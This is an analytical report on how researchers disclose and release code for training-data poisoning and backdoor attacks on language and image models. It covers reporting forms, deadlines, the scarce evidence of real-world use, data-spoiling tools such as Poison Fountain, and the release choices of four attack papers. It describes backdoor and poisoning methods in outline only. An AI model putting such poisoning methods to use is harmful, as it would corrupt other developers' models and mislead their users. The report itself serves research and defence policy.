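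FLARE-AI, a free online form released on 1 July 2026, provides part of this system. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all, and it turns the answers into a standard report that the researcher can download or send to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases. Researchers can also send it to CERT/CC, whose staff can contact all the affected companies and assign CVE identifiers. That would spare researchers much of the work of finding and filling in each company's form, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

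The system was still a demonstration at its launch. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Longpre and colleagues also deferred work on flaws that spread through shared training data or fine-tuned models. A researcher can already describe a training attack in the form, but the part of the system meant to trace who is affected doesn't yet follow data from one developer to another.

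### Whether a 90-day deadline has any effect

AI developers generally have no duty to answer a researcher. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act set deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents from 11 September 2026, but these apply to manufacturers' reports to the authorities. Among policies that mention AI, 65 per cent give a time for responding to reports, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. These response times are voluntary, and a reply within the stated time may only confirm that the company received the report.

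A deadline can be useful even though AI companies have no duty to meet it. Software vendors weren't bound by Project Zero's deadline, but they usually met it. A deadline works when the recipient can do something about the problem and would be harmed by its publication.

A disclosure deadline can work for a backdoor in one company's model, because the company knows that customers will blame it and may have a clean earlier version to restore. If the company does nothing by the deadline, the researcher can announce that the backdoor exists without revealing the trigger, which puts pressure on the company and gives attackers very little help. For an altered model on a public hub, a 90-day deadline is far too long, because removing a file takes minutes and more people download it every day.

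A general poisoning method puts much less pressure on any one developer than an attack that works only against that developer. The developer's customers have no obviously safer rival to move to, and the developer can truthfully say that the whole industry has the same problem. That may change if one developer shows that its filters stop the attack, because the others would then have to explain why theirs don't.

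The length of the deadline also affects the danger less than it does in software. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to build a filter. If it starts as soon as the report arrives, it will finish a month before a 90-day deadline. If it ignores the report until the paper appears on day 90, the filter will be ready on day 150. That delay does no harm if the next training run starts on day 200, because the developer can filter all its data before the run begins. If the run starts on day 120, the model may learn from text that attackers planted after reading the paper. An outside researcher usually doesn't know the date of the next run, so it helps to ask the developer before choosing a deadline.

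Even when a deadline can't make anyone act faster, it stops a company from keeping a finding secret by never replying, because the researcher can publish the description on a date everyone knew in advance. The company's silence is a poor reason to publish the attack code as well, since every other developer remains just as exposed to the attack.

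## Whether published training attacks have been used outside the laboratory

Withholding attack code protects people only if somebody would otherwise use it against real models. In software security, estimates of the share of published flaws that attackers exploit range from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent, depending on the lists and sensors used. Nobody has a similar figure for training attacks. The public record up to late 2026 contains many demonstrations, some open campaigns to spoil training data and a few vague reports from companies. It appears to contain no well-documented case of a criminal using a published training attack to plant a backdoor in somebody else's language model.

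### Why nobody has a count

Training attacks have no equivalent of the CVE List of software flaws, and no sensor on a company's network would record them. Even a full list of incidents would not show what share of published attacks people had used. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) notes that the same weakness can lead to several incidents and that several weaknesses can contribute to a single incident.

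*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents. It lists several public collections of AI incidents and attacks, including the AI Incident Database, MITRE ATLAS and a monitor run by the OECD. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused harm, so a backdoor that nobody has triggered would not qualify. Evidence can also be lost when logs are deleted. European law requires certain AI systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to recognise an attack that builds up gradually.

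Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 AI security incidents of all kinds by combining earlier reports with new ones. Many happened because organisations had neglected standard security and privacy practices. Published accounts usually left out so much about the company and its system that the team could not properly study the attackers' motives.

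### Altered models on public hubs

Reports of "malicious models" on public hubs often describe ordinary malware. Some model file formats can hold code that runs when somebody opens the file. An attacker can use that code to steal the downloader's passwords without changing how the model behaves. A virus scanner can look for the code, and a safer file format can exclude it. Neither measure affects a backdoor installed by training, which exists only in the model's parameters. A count of infected files therefore doesn't measure how often people use training attacks.

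Altering a model's behaviour is also cheap. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100 and left almost no trace. This was a researcher's test with no known victim. Cost is therefore unlikely to deter criminals, but the test isn't evidence that any of them have done the same. A criminal who had poisoned a model would have no reason to announce it, and the people who downloaded the model might never find out.

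### Planted text that surfaced in AI answers

Several people have got AI products to repeat things they had made up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that one group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In February, Google's AI Overviews described an invented cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as wearing a top hat, speaking Cantonese and liking sweets (Wilkowski, *AI poisoning*, 2026). A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) described another stunt, which went viral at about the same time, as either low-effort data poisoning or the kind of manipulation used to climb search rankings.

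The second description probably fits all three cases better. A search summary comes from a model that reads web pages when somebody asks a question, so planted text can change the answer without entering any training data. A researcher can check this by asking the same model with web search switched off. If the falsehood disappears, it came from the web pages the model read and not from its training. These stunts needed no published research, since anyone who can post on a website can try one. The known harm was slight.

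Text planted for training may never reach a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) breaks the chance that it does into steps, which in simplified form are

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured) × P(kept)

The attacker has to get the text onto a web page, a crawler has to capture it, and the developer's data cleaning has to leave it in. With invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for these steps, 12 per cent of attempts would get the text into the training data.

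### Tools for spoiling training data

The clearest evidence that deliberate junk has reached training data comes from tools whose makers advertise them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain, which serves faulty text and code, and of two tarpits, programs that trap AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They found 564 different documents from such tools in Common Crawl. They also found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

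That is more than twice the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison is misleading. Their documents all taught a model the same response to the same trigger, while the tools produce nonsense or assorted errors, which give a model no single behaviour to learn. Developers also clean Common Crawl data before using it. Zhang and colleagues traced where the tools' output went but did not show that it made any commercial model worse.

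Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to its faulty code. Its website says that its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and a member told The Register that they work for major American AI companies, according to Futurism. When Zhang and colleagues checked samples of the code by hand, 66.5 per cent contained invented facts, broken logic or wrong uses of other software. A public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's output, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. The largest AI companies may have better filters, but smaller developers who rely on public ones have little protection.

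Research showing that a small amount of poisoned data can do serious damage inspired the Poison Fountain project, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The article does not name the research, but the description fits a study by Souly and colleagues, who withheld their code. If that was the study, withholding the code made no difference, because the finding was enough to encourage the project and Poison Fountain did not need the code to produce faulty programs, which are easy to make.

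Researchers released Nightshade as a ready-made tool that artists use to alter their pictures so that an image model trained on them learns the wrong thing. In tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image model, responded to a particular request. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release. Later research found that such protections weaken once the people training the model adapt to them.

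The downloads don't show how often Nightshade was used, and neither they nor the tests show that it harmed a commercial model. Many of its users would also describe using it as self-defence. Nightshade is still the best evidence that a convenient tool reaches large numbers of people who could not have built one from a paper.

More people seem to be interested in data poisoning than practise it. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. But when Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit communities that argue about AI, they found that only 4.6 per cent of the anti-AI actions people discussed or reported involved data poisoning. Altering images before posting them, which the team counted separately, was much more common. Wilkowski doubts that poisoning is much use for resisting AI companies.

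### What practitioners report

Companies might know of attacks that never became public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17 per cent said somebody had got round or interfered with their AI systems, but most of their descriptions were vague or concerned other problems, such as data breaches. Only two people (1.4 per cent) described poisoning.

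One of the two participants said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other said that data labelers at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. This is probably the survey's clearest report of a malicious training attack, and the labelers did not need a research paper to carry it out. A third participant had seen something that looked like poisoning but turned out to be a badly configured filter.

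The team recruited the 139 participants through personal contacts and online communities, so they weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share who had encountered poisoning could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 5 per cent. Because the survey predates ChatGPT, few participants can have been describing systems like today's.

Several researchers think the low numbers reflect unrealistic assumptions in academic work. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared published attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30 per cent. Yet 71.6 per cent of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data.

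Those companies can still be attacked. About half of those with closed training data had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it, or did not rule this out. Of all participants, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned models somebody else had made, which may already contain a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' result also weakens the objection about percentages.

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to poisoning research on language models. Papers seldom justify the assumption that an attacker can access the data, and later stages of training may dilute whatever the attacker planted. The second objection doesn't always hold. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) that researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic put a backdoor into models during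 pretraining, and that it survived several kinds of further training on clean data, including reinforcement learning. The first objection is harder to answer because companies rarely disclose how they choose and check their data.

The best reason to think that training attacks really are rare is that criminals have easier options. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. A criminal who wants a company's customer records can get them faster and much more reliably by tricking an employee than by poisoning the company's next model. The delay and uncertainty are less of a deterrent to a government, which can wait, or to someone who mainly wants to damage AI companies.

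### How many attacks could have gone unnoticed

A low count of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare if people seldom notice them. In the Berkeley team's tests, the backdoored model never gave the attacker's hidden command in answer to ordinary requests. When the trigger was present, it gave the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests.

Suppose that λ is the expected number of real uses of some kind of training attack, and d is the chance that any one use becomes public. If the uses are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events), the chance that the public hears of none is

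e^(−λd)

The probability of an empty record falls to 5 per cent when λd is about 3, and is lower if λ is greater than 3/d. Statisticians therefore call 3/d the 95 per cent upper bound on λ.

| Chance that a use becomes public (d) | Upper bound on expected uses when none has become public |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

For the use of an attack to become public, someone must notice odd behaviour, trace it to tampering and tell people. If the chances of these steps were, for illustration, 10 per cent, 50 per cent and 20 per cent, then d, the chance that a use becomes public, would be 1 in 100, and up to 300 uses would be consistent with no public reports. For recent attacks, d is lower because there has been less time to discover their use.

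Nobody knows how many attacks go unnoticed. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners to estimate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread so widely around 50 that the team judged them too uninformative to use. Earlier interviews, cited in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), showed that practitioners were not equipped to detect or respond to attacks on their systems.

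The value of d also depends on the attack. People would soon notice poison that makes a model produce gibberish in ordinary use, and d is close to 1 for a campaign whose organizers publicize it. The public record will therefore consist mostly of stunts, protests and demonstrations, even if less visible attacks are also happening.

A lack of reported cases is good evidence that nobody uses an attack only if the attack is easy to notice. A hard-to-detect backdoor could be used 300 times without a single public report. An author who wants to release attack code would do better to argue that attackers already have easier methods.

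An author who withholds code because such attacks are "surely" in use has no better evidence. The 300 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the lack of reported cases is consistent with zero uses at every value of d. Suppose somebody initially thinks that 20 secret uses and none are equally likely. If d is 1 in 100, hearing of no cases should lower the chance of 20 uses only from 50 to about 45 per cent. If d is one half, that chance should fall to less than 0.01 per cent. When attacks are hard to notice, a lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence, and either author needs other grounds for confidence.

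If few real attacks have been recorded, the reason matters more than the number in deciding whether to release attack code. Releasing it will probably change little if attackers avoid these attacks because poisoned data is hard to deliver and phishing is easy. But if they only lack a working program, releasing one could start the attacks. A usable tool can spread quickly, as Nightshade did in its first five days.

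## What authors of training attacks have released, and their reasons

Researchers who publish a training attack must decide what to do with their code without knowing how many people, if any, would misuse it. Their decisions differ across four recent papers.

Souly and colleagues poisoned models with a few hundred planted documents, but described their method only in words and released neither code nor data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives models a hidden preference through fine-tuning data that looks harmless. None of the defences the researchers applied to the data reliably stopped it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes how to alter image models so that a backdoor stays inactive until somebody fine-tunes the model on clean data. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized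 Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use fewer poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in models that analyse and repair program code.

| Team | Released | Withheld | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | A description | Code and data | Code or data might help attackers; the attack was already known; publicity helps defenders |
| Draganov and colleagues | Code for the attack and for the defences they tested, four labelled poisoned datasets, and a classifier trained to recognise them | Altered models | The paper already discloses the attack; defenders need to reproduce it; it is too simple for gating to protect anyone |
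| Jin and colleagues | Code and instructions for repeating the experiments | Altered models | Withholding the models reduces the risk of misuse |
| Lee and colleagues | A description (their ethics statement does not mention code) | Poisoned data and altered models | The attack is not new in kind; no specific product was affected, so coordinated disclosure did not apply |

The attack by Jin and colleagues depends on somebody downloading an altered model. They withheld the models they had made but published the code for making them, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Anyone who can run the code can make another altered model, so withholding the finished ones mainly protects people who might download one by mistake and stops would-be attackers who could upload a file to a hub but couldn't run a training program.

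Draganov and colleagues also withheld their altered models, but they released poisoned data. They labelled each dataset as poisoned and explained that it was meant to teach fondness for a politician, a country or a religion. The labels protect careful users, but they are lost if somebody copies the examples into a larger collection. The behaviour is mild compared with leaking private data, though the team warns that the same method could bias a commercial model for or against a company or a demographic group.

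### Whether the reasons hold

Souly et al. and Lee et al. both point out that other researchers had already published similar attacks. That is a good reason to publish a description, since it tells attackers little they couldn't have read elsewhere. But it also weakens the case for withholding materials, because the materials wouldn't add much either if attackers already have what they need.

In both papers, too, the part that matters is new. Lee and colleagues found a way to get the same result with fewer poisoned examples, which makes an attack easier to carry out and harder to spot. Souly and colleagues gave people a new reason to think that poisoning large models is feasible, and they acknowledge that this could make malicious people more likely to try. Withholding code does not reduce that risk, and the Poison Fountain project, which such research apparently inspired, never needed the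 researchers' code.

Souly and colleagues also argue that publicity favours defenders, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This argument works for data that a developer has yet to train on. It applies less to people who are already using a poisoned model, and an attacker who has read about a defence can design the next poisoned examples with it in mind. The argument would also favour publishing the code, since a developer who can run an attack has a better idea of what to look for. The team's only stated reason for treating code differently is that releasing it might make attackers more capable.

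Draganov and colleagues are probably right that gating would have protected few people. Fine-tuning one open-weight model on their data took about an hour on a single high-end GPU. The whole study, including fees for training commercial models, cost several thousand dollars, and an attacker needs only one working version. By the earlier estimates for a simple attack, withholding the code would have delayed someone with a capable AI agent by a few days at most.

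But if an attacker can rebuild the attack that easily, so can a security team, which weakens the claim that defenders need the code. Defenders mostly gain a common standard, because everyone can test against the same poisoned data and see exactly how each published defence failed. Releasing the datasets and the defence code without the attack code would provide much of that benefit. The classifier is less useful, because in the team's own tests a classifier trained on samples of the same poison stopped only one of the four attacks.

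Readers can act on some findings without any code, which leaves an author who reports them with almost nothing to withhold. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), for example, showed that poisoned fine-tuning examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when somebody adds clean ones. The result also makes it harder to judge whether a poisoned dataset is safe to share. An author could train a model on the dataset, see no effect and publish the data, and somebody else could then create a working backdoor by mixing in ordinary data.

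Lee and colleagues' point about products is correct in a narrow sense. They attacked their own copies of CodeBERT and CodeT5, two freely available models, which did not affect the copies that other people download. They also worked offline and uploaded nothing to a public repository or model hub. But a method that works on models trained on public code concerns everyone who trains models on such code. Maintainers of code datasets and companies that sell coding assistants, among others, could use a warning.

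*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends trying to alert the makers of freely available models too. For a small developer, that can mean opening an issue on the page that hosts the model or emailing the people who wrote the paper about it. This takes little effort, although an old model may no longer have a maintainer.

Two of the other teams did use a commercial product, OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Souly and colleagues ran some of their fine-tuning attacks there on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Draganov and colleagues used it for GPT-4.1. OpenAI can screen the data that customers upload, so it was an obvious company to notify. In their statements on the risks of publication, neither team mentions telling OpenAI, though they may have done so without recording it.

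### What 80 papers did

To see what researchers normally do, Lent and colleagues also reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security, published between 2019 and 2024 at computational linguistics conferences and workshops. Of these, 33 dealt with backdoors, 33 with inputs altered to fool a model, and 14 with recovering private data from a model's internal representations. Forty-one papers (51 per cent) did not discuss ethics, 29 (36 per cent) came without usable code, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

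The count of zero is partly a result of how they searched. They looked for words such as "disclose" and "contact", so they would have missed a team that told a company privately and didn't mention it in the paper. They also left out preprints and papers from security conferences, where researchers have been reporting flaws to vendors for much longer. Even so, if researchers in this field often warned developers, at least one or two of the 80 papers would probably mention it.

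The team published its full list of papers, which makes it possible to count what happened to the code for backdoor research in particular.

| Main contribution of the backdoor paper | Papers | Code available | Empty page or broken link | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Defence | 16 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 21 | 4 | 8 |

Attack papers came with code more often than defence papers did, and all four of the empty pages and broken links belonged to defences. If authors were withholding code mainly for safety, attack papers would come with code less often. Ten of the 11 attack papers with code discussed possible misuse, compared with one of the four without. So most authors who discussed misuse still published their code, and most who didn't publish it gave no sign that safety was the reason. The numbers are small, and careful teams may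 be better at both writing ethics sections and tidying up code. But the results are consistent with the earlier survey of papers on AI hacking agents, which found that authors seldom withheld code for security reasons.

Lent and colleagues argue that missing code hurts defenders more than attackers, because criminals will always find time to rebuild a worthwhile attack, while defenders are busy with alerts and incidents and need something they can run at once. They did not measure this. Their argument leaves out unskilled attackers who depend on released code, and AI agents weaken it because a busy security team can now have an agent rebuild the attack.

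Their advice is less one-sided than the argument. They advise authors to publish code "when appropriate" and otherwise to explain in the paper why they didn't. If the code is too dangerous to publish, they also want authors to ask whether the attack should be described in public at all. That is a fair question about a simple attack, which a capable reader can soon rebuild from the description, but it matters less for an intricate one.

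### What conferences ask for

Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, has expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify anything they withhold. An author could cite the danger of misuse as a justification.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, leaves more of the choice to authors, who fill in a checklist about their work. Jin and colleagues reprint the checklist's questions and guidance with their answers. The conference encourages authors to publish code and data but accepts that this may not be possible. Reviewers cannot reject a paper merely because the code is missing, unless the code is the main contribution, as with a new benchmark. A team that proposes a standard set of poisoning attacks for testing defences therefore has less freedom to withhold its code than a team that reports a single attack.

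Every NeurIPS paper must give readers "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For a new algorithm, a clear description is enough. For a new model, authors can offer access to a hosted copy or explain how to build one. The conference also accepts restricted access, such as access for registered users only. A paper that releases only a description can meet these rules only if the description is detailed enough for other people, including attackers, to repeat the work.

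A separate NeurIPS question covers safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse" but does not mention code. Jin and colleagues answered that they release no backdoored models and only the code needed to reproduce their results. This fully answers the question as worded, even though the code can produce any number of such models. Draganov and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also discuss data and models more carefully than programs, so the wording may be as much a result of the field's habit as a cause of it.

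NeurIPS asks only for a good-faith effort, and authors can answer that their paper poses no such risk. Under a question about wider effects on society, it mentions gated release and publishing a defence along with an attack as possible precautions, but requires neither. Authors can withhold attack code, but the guidance gives them little help in deciding whether to.

The rules also allow authors to let reviewers run an attack and then publish only its description, an option authors could use more deliberately. NeurIPS asks authors who submit code for review to remove their names from it, so reviewers can see a program before the public does. Readers would have to trust that the reviewers ran the attack, but that is better than nobody outside the team having seen it work.

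### What is lost without the code

When the original materials aren't available, people who test defences have to imitate the attack, and a poor imitation may be easier to stop. Draganov and colleagues had a version of this problem when checking that one of their filters worked on older attacks. They rebuilt two attacks from an earlier paper using harmless questions. The filter, which had a full account of each attack, removed all 1,035 poisoned examples in each set and none of the 1,035 clean ones.

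Draganov and colleagues did not train a model on the rebuilt data, so the perfect score doesn't show that the imitations would have worked as attacks. They acknowledge this and published the rebuilt data, so others can test whether the imitations work.

A defence that works against an imitation of an attack may fail against the real one. Suppose a filter removes 95 per cent of imitation poisoned documents but only 60 per cent of real ones (these rates are invented). If an attacker gets 1,000 real poisoned documents into a web crawl, a developer who tested the filter on imitations would expect 50 to survive, but 400 would. That is more than enough to plant Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which 50 documents would be too few to do.

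Missing code also makes it hard to tell a weak attack from a badly copied one. Jin and colleagues compared their attack with four older ones and found that, under more realistic conditions, older attacks often worked only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. This helps defenders because it suggests the earlier papers described a narrower threat than readers may have assumed. But a team can also get a low score by rebuilding an older attack incorrectly. Jin and colleagues published their code, so a sceptical reader can check for such mistakes.

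Souly and colleagues' results are harder to check than Draganov and colleagues'. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data hardly did, while Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their own attack. The attacks are different, so both findings may be right. Knowing which is more typical would be valuable because, if the share matters, a developer gets some protection just by training on more clean data. Anybody with a suitable graphics processor can rerun the open-weight part of Draganov and colleagues' study, but to repeat Souly and colleagues' main experiment, another team would have to write the code and then pretrain models of up to 13 billion parameters.

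For that experiment, computing power is a bigger obstacle than code, and only releasing the trained models would remove it. Authors seem least willing to release altered models, yet people who build detectors need them most. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on screening data and should also examine models after training. Other researchers can use their code to make practice models in about an hour each. Nobody can make an altered version of a large pretrained model that quickly, but sharing one with a few detector teams would be fairly safe if the attack only makes it produce gibberish on cue.

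Souly and colleagues could test their language-switching backdoor without pretraining another large model because the Pythia developers had published their training code and copies of each model saved at many points during training. Pythia was not an attack release, but it shows how much work a complete release can save.

There is also direct evidence that researchers reuse harmful training data when they can get it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for studying how training on bad examples in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in general, draws on at least 18 datasets from six earlier papers. Each dataset has between 362 and about 33,000 examples, and the collection includes wrong medical advice and insecure code. The availability of these datasets made it possible to compare many kinds of bad training side by side. Draganov and colleagues also tested their filters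 on a poisoned dataset from BackdoorLLM, a public collection of backdoor attacks.

These cases show that people use shared material, but not how much sooner a defence arrived because of it, or whether the same researchers would have managed by making their own. Finding out would require comparing what defenders did after attacks were published with and without code, as Arora and colleagues compared software flaws before and after disclosure. The benefit and harm of releasing code are therefore both real, but neither has been measured.

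If authors share material only with people they know, some researchers will be affected more than others. Most of the papers in Lent and colleagues' survey came from institutions in Asia, while documents on how to govern AI come overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States. If a few Western companies and institutes decided who got access, they could unintentionally shut out much of the field.

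Language adds to the problem. English appeared in 97 per cent of the surveyed papers, and only one paper covered a language with very little data, Tibetan. Lent and colleagues cite research suggesting that multilingual models may be easier to attack, including with backdoors. A team that builds models for a small language would have to adapt an attack to that language to test whether a defence still works, but the gatekeepers who control access to the attack may not have heard of the team.

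### Gates, delays and partial releases

A gated release needs someone to answer requests. The Grover team found checking applicants a burden, and an academic project may have nobody to do it once a student has graduated. In Lent and colleagues' survey, five of the 56 papers that linked to a public code page had a broken link or a page with no code. This is only indirect evidence about gated releases, but keeping a public page up takes almost no effort, so authors are likely to do worse at answering emails for years.

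Each step of a gate also loses some of the people it was meant to serve. Suppose 50 defence teams could use a set of poisoned data. If 60 per cent of them apply, 70 per cent of those get an answer and 80 per cent of those pass the check, about 17 teams receive it. These rates are invented, but none is especially low, and still only a third of the teams get the data. An author who chooses a gate should name an institution to run it, and say in the paper how to apply and how long an answer should take.

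Some defenders don't need to receive the attack material, because a laboratory can test their detectors for them, as in the TrojAI programme. Unknown teams are treated the same as famous ones. A team learns how well its detector did but not much about why it failed, so this approach is better for testing a finished defence than for inventing one.

Lent and colleagues recommend telling the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and recording this in the paper. They cite a 2024 case in which researchers found a way to copy part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI and published after the company had responded. That worked because one company was responsible for the problem and could reduce it, which is not true of a general poisoning method. Lent and colleagues also point out that researchers can run an experiment on dozens of models by adding computers, but somebody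 still has to write to each developer and answer the replies.

Delaying the release of code can be useful even if nobody promises a fix. The author can publish a description of the attack, see whether developers respond and whether other people have rebuilt it, and release the code later if withholding it no longer protects anyone. None of the four teams in the table set out such a plan. Without a date or a stated condition, a delay can easily become permanent, and readers can't tell whether the author intends to release the code at all.

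An author can also release a defence and a set of poisoned examples to test it on, but withhold the program that made the examples. This works best when the examples teach a harmless behaviour, such as answering in another language. Defenders can still study what the poison looks like and what it does to a model, but an attacker who wants to teach a more harmful behaviour has to rebuild the method, when with the program they might only have to change a few lines. Given what *Homeopathic Learning* found, the author should test the examples mixed with clean data as well as alone. The author should also store them in a form that web crawlers won't collect by accident.

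Publishing only the defence carries some risk. Some teams in the survey wrote that nobody could misuse a defence, but another warned that attackers could study its method to avoid it. A fixed test set becomes less useful as developers gradually fit their detectors to its examples. Making new examples then requires the withheld program or a copy of it. The author could give the program to a testing laboratory, which could keep supplying defenders with new examples without making the code public.
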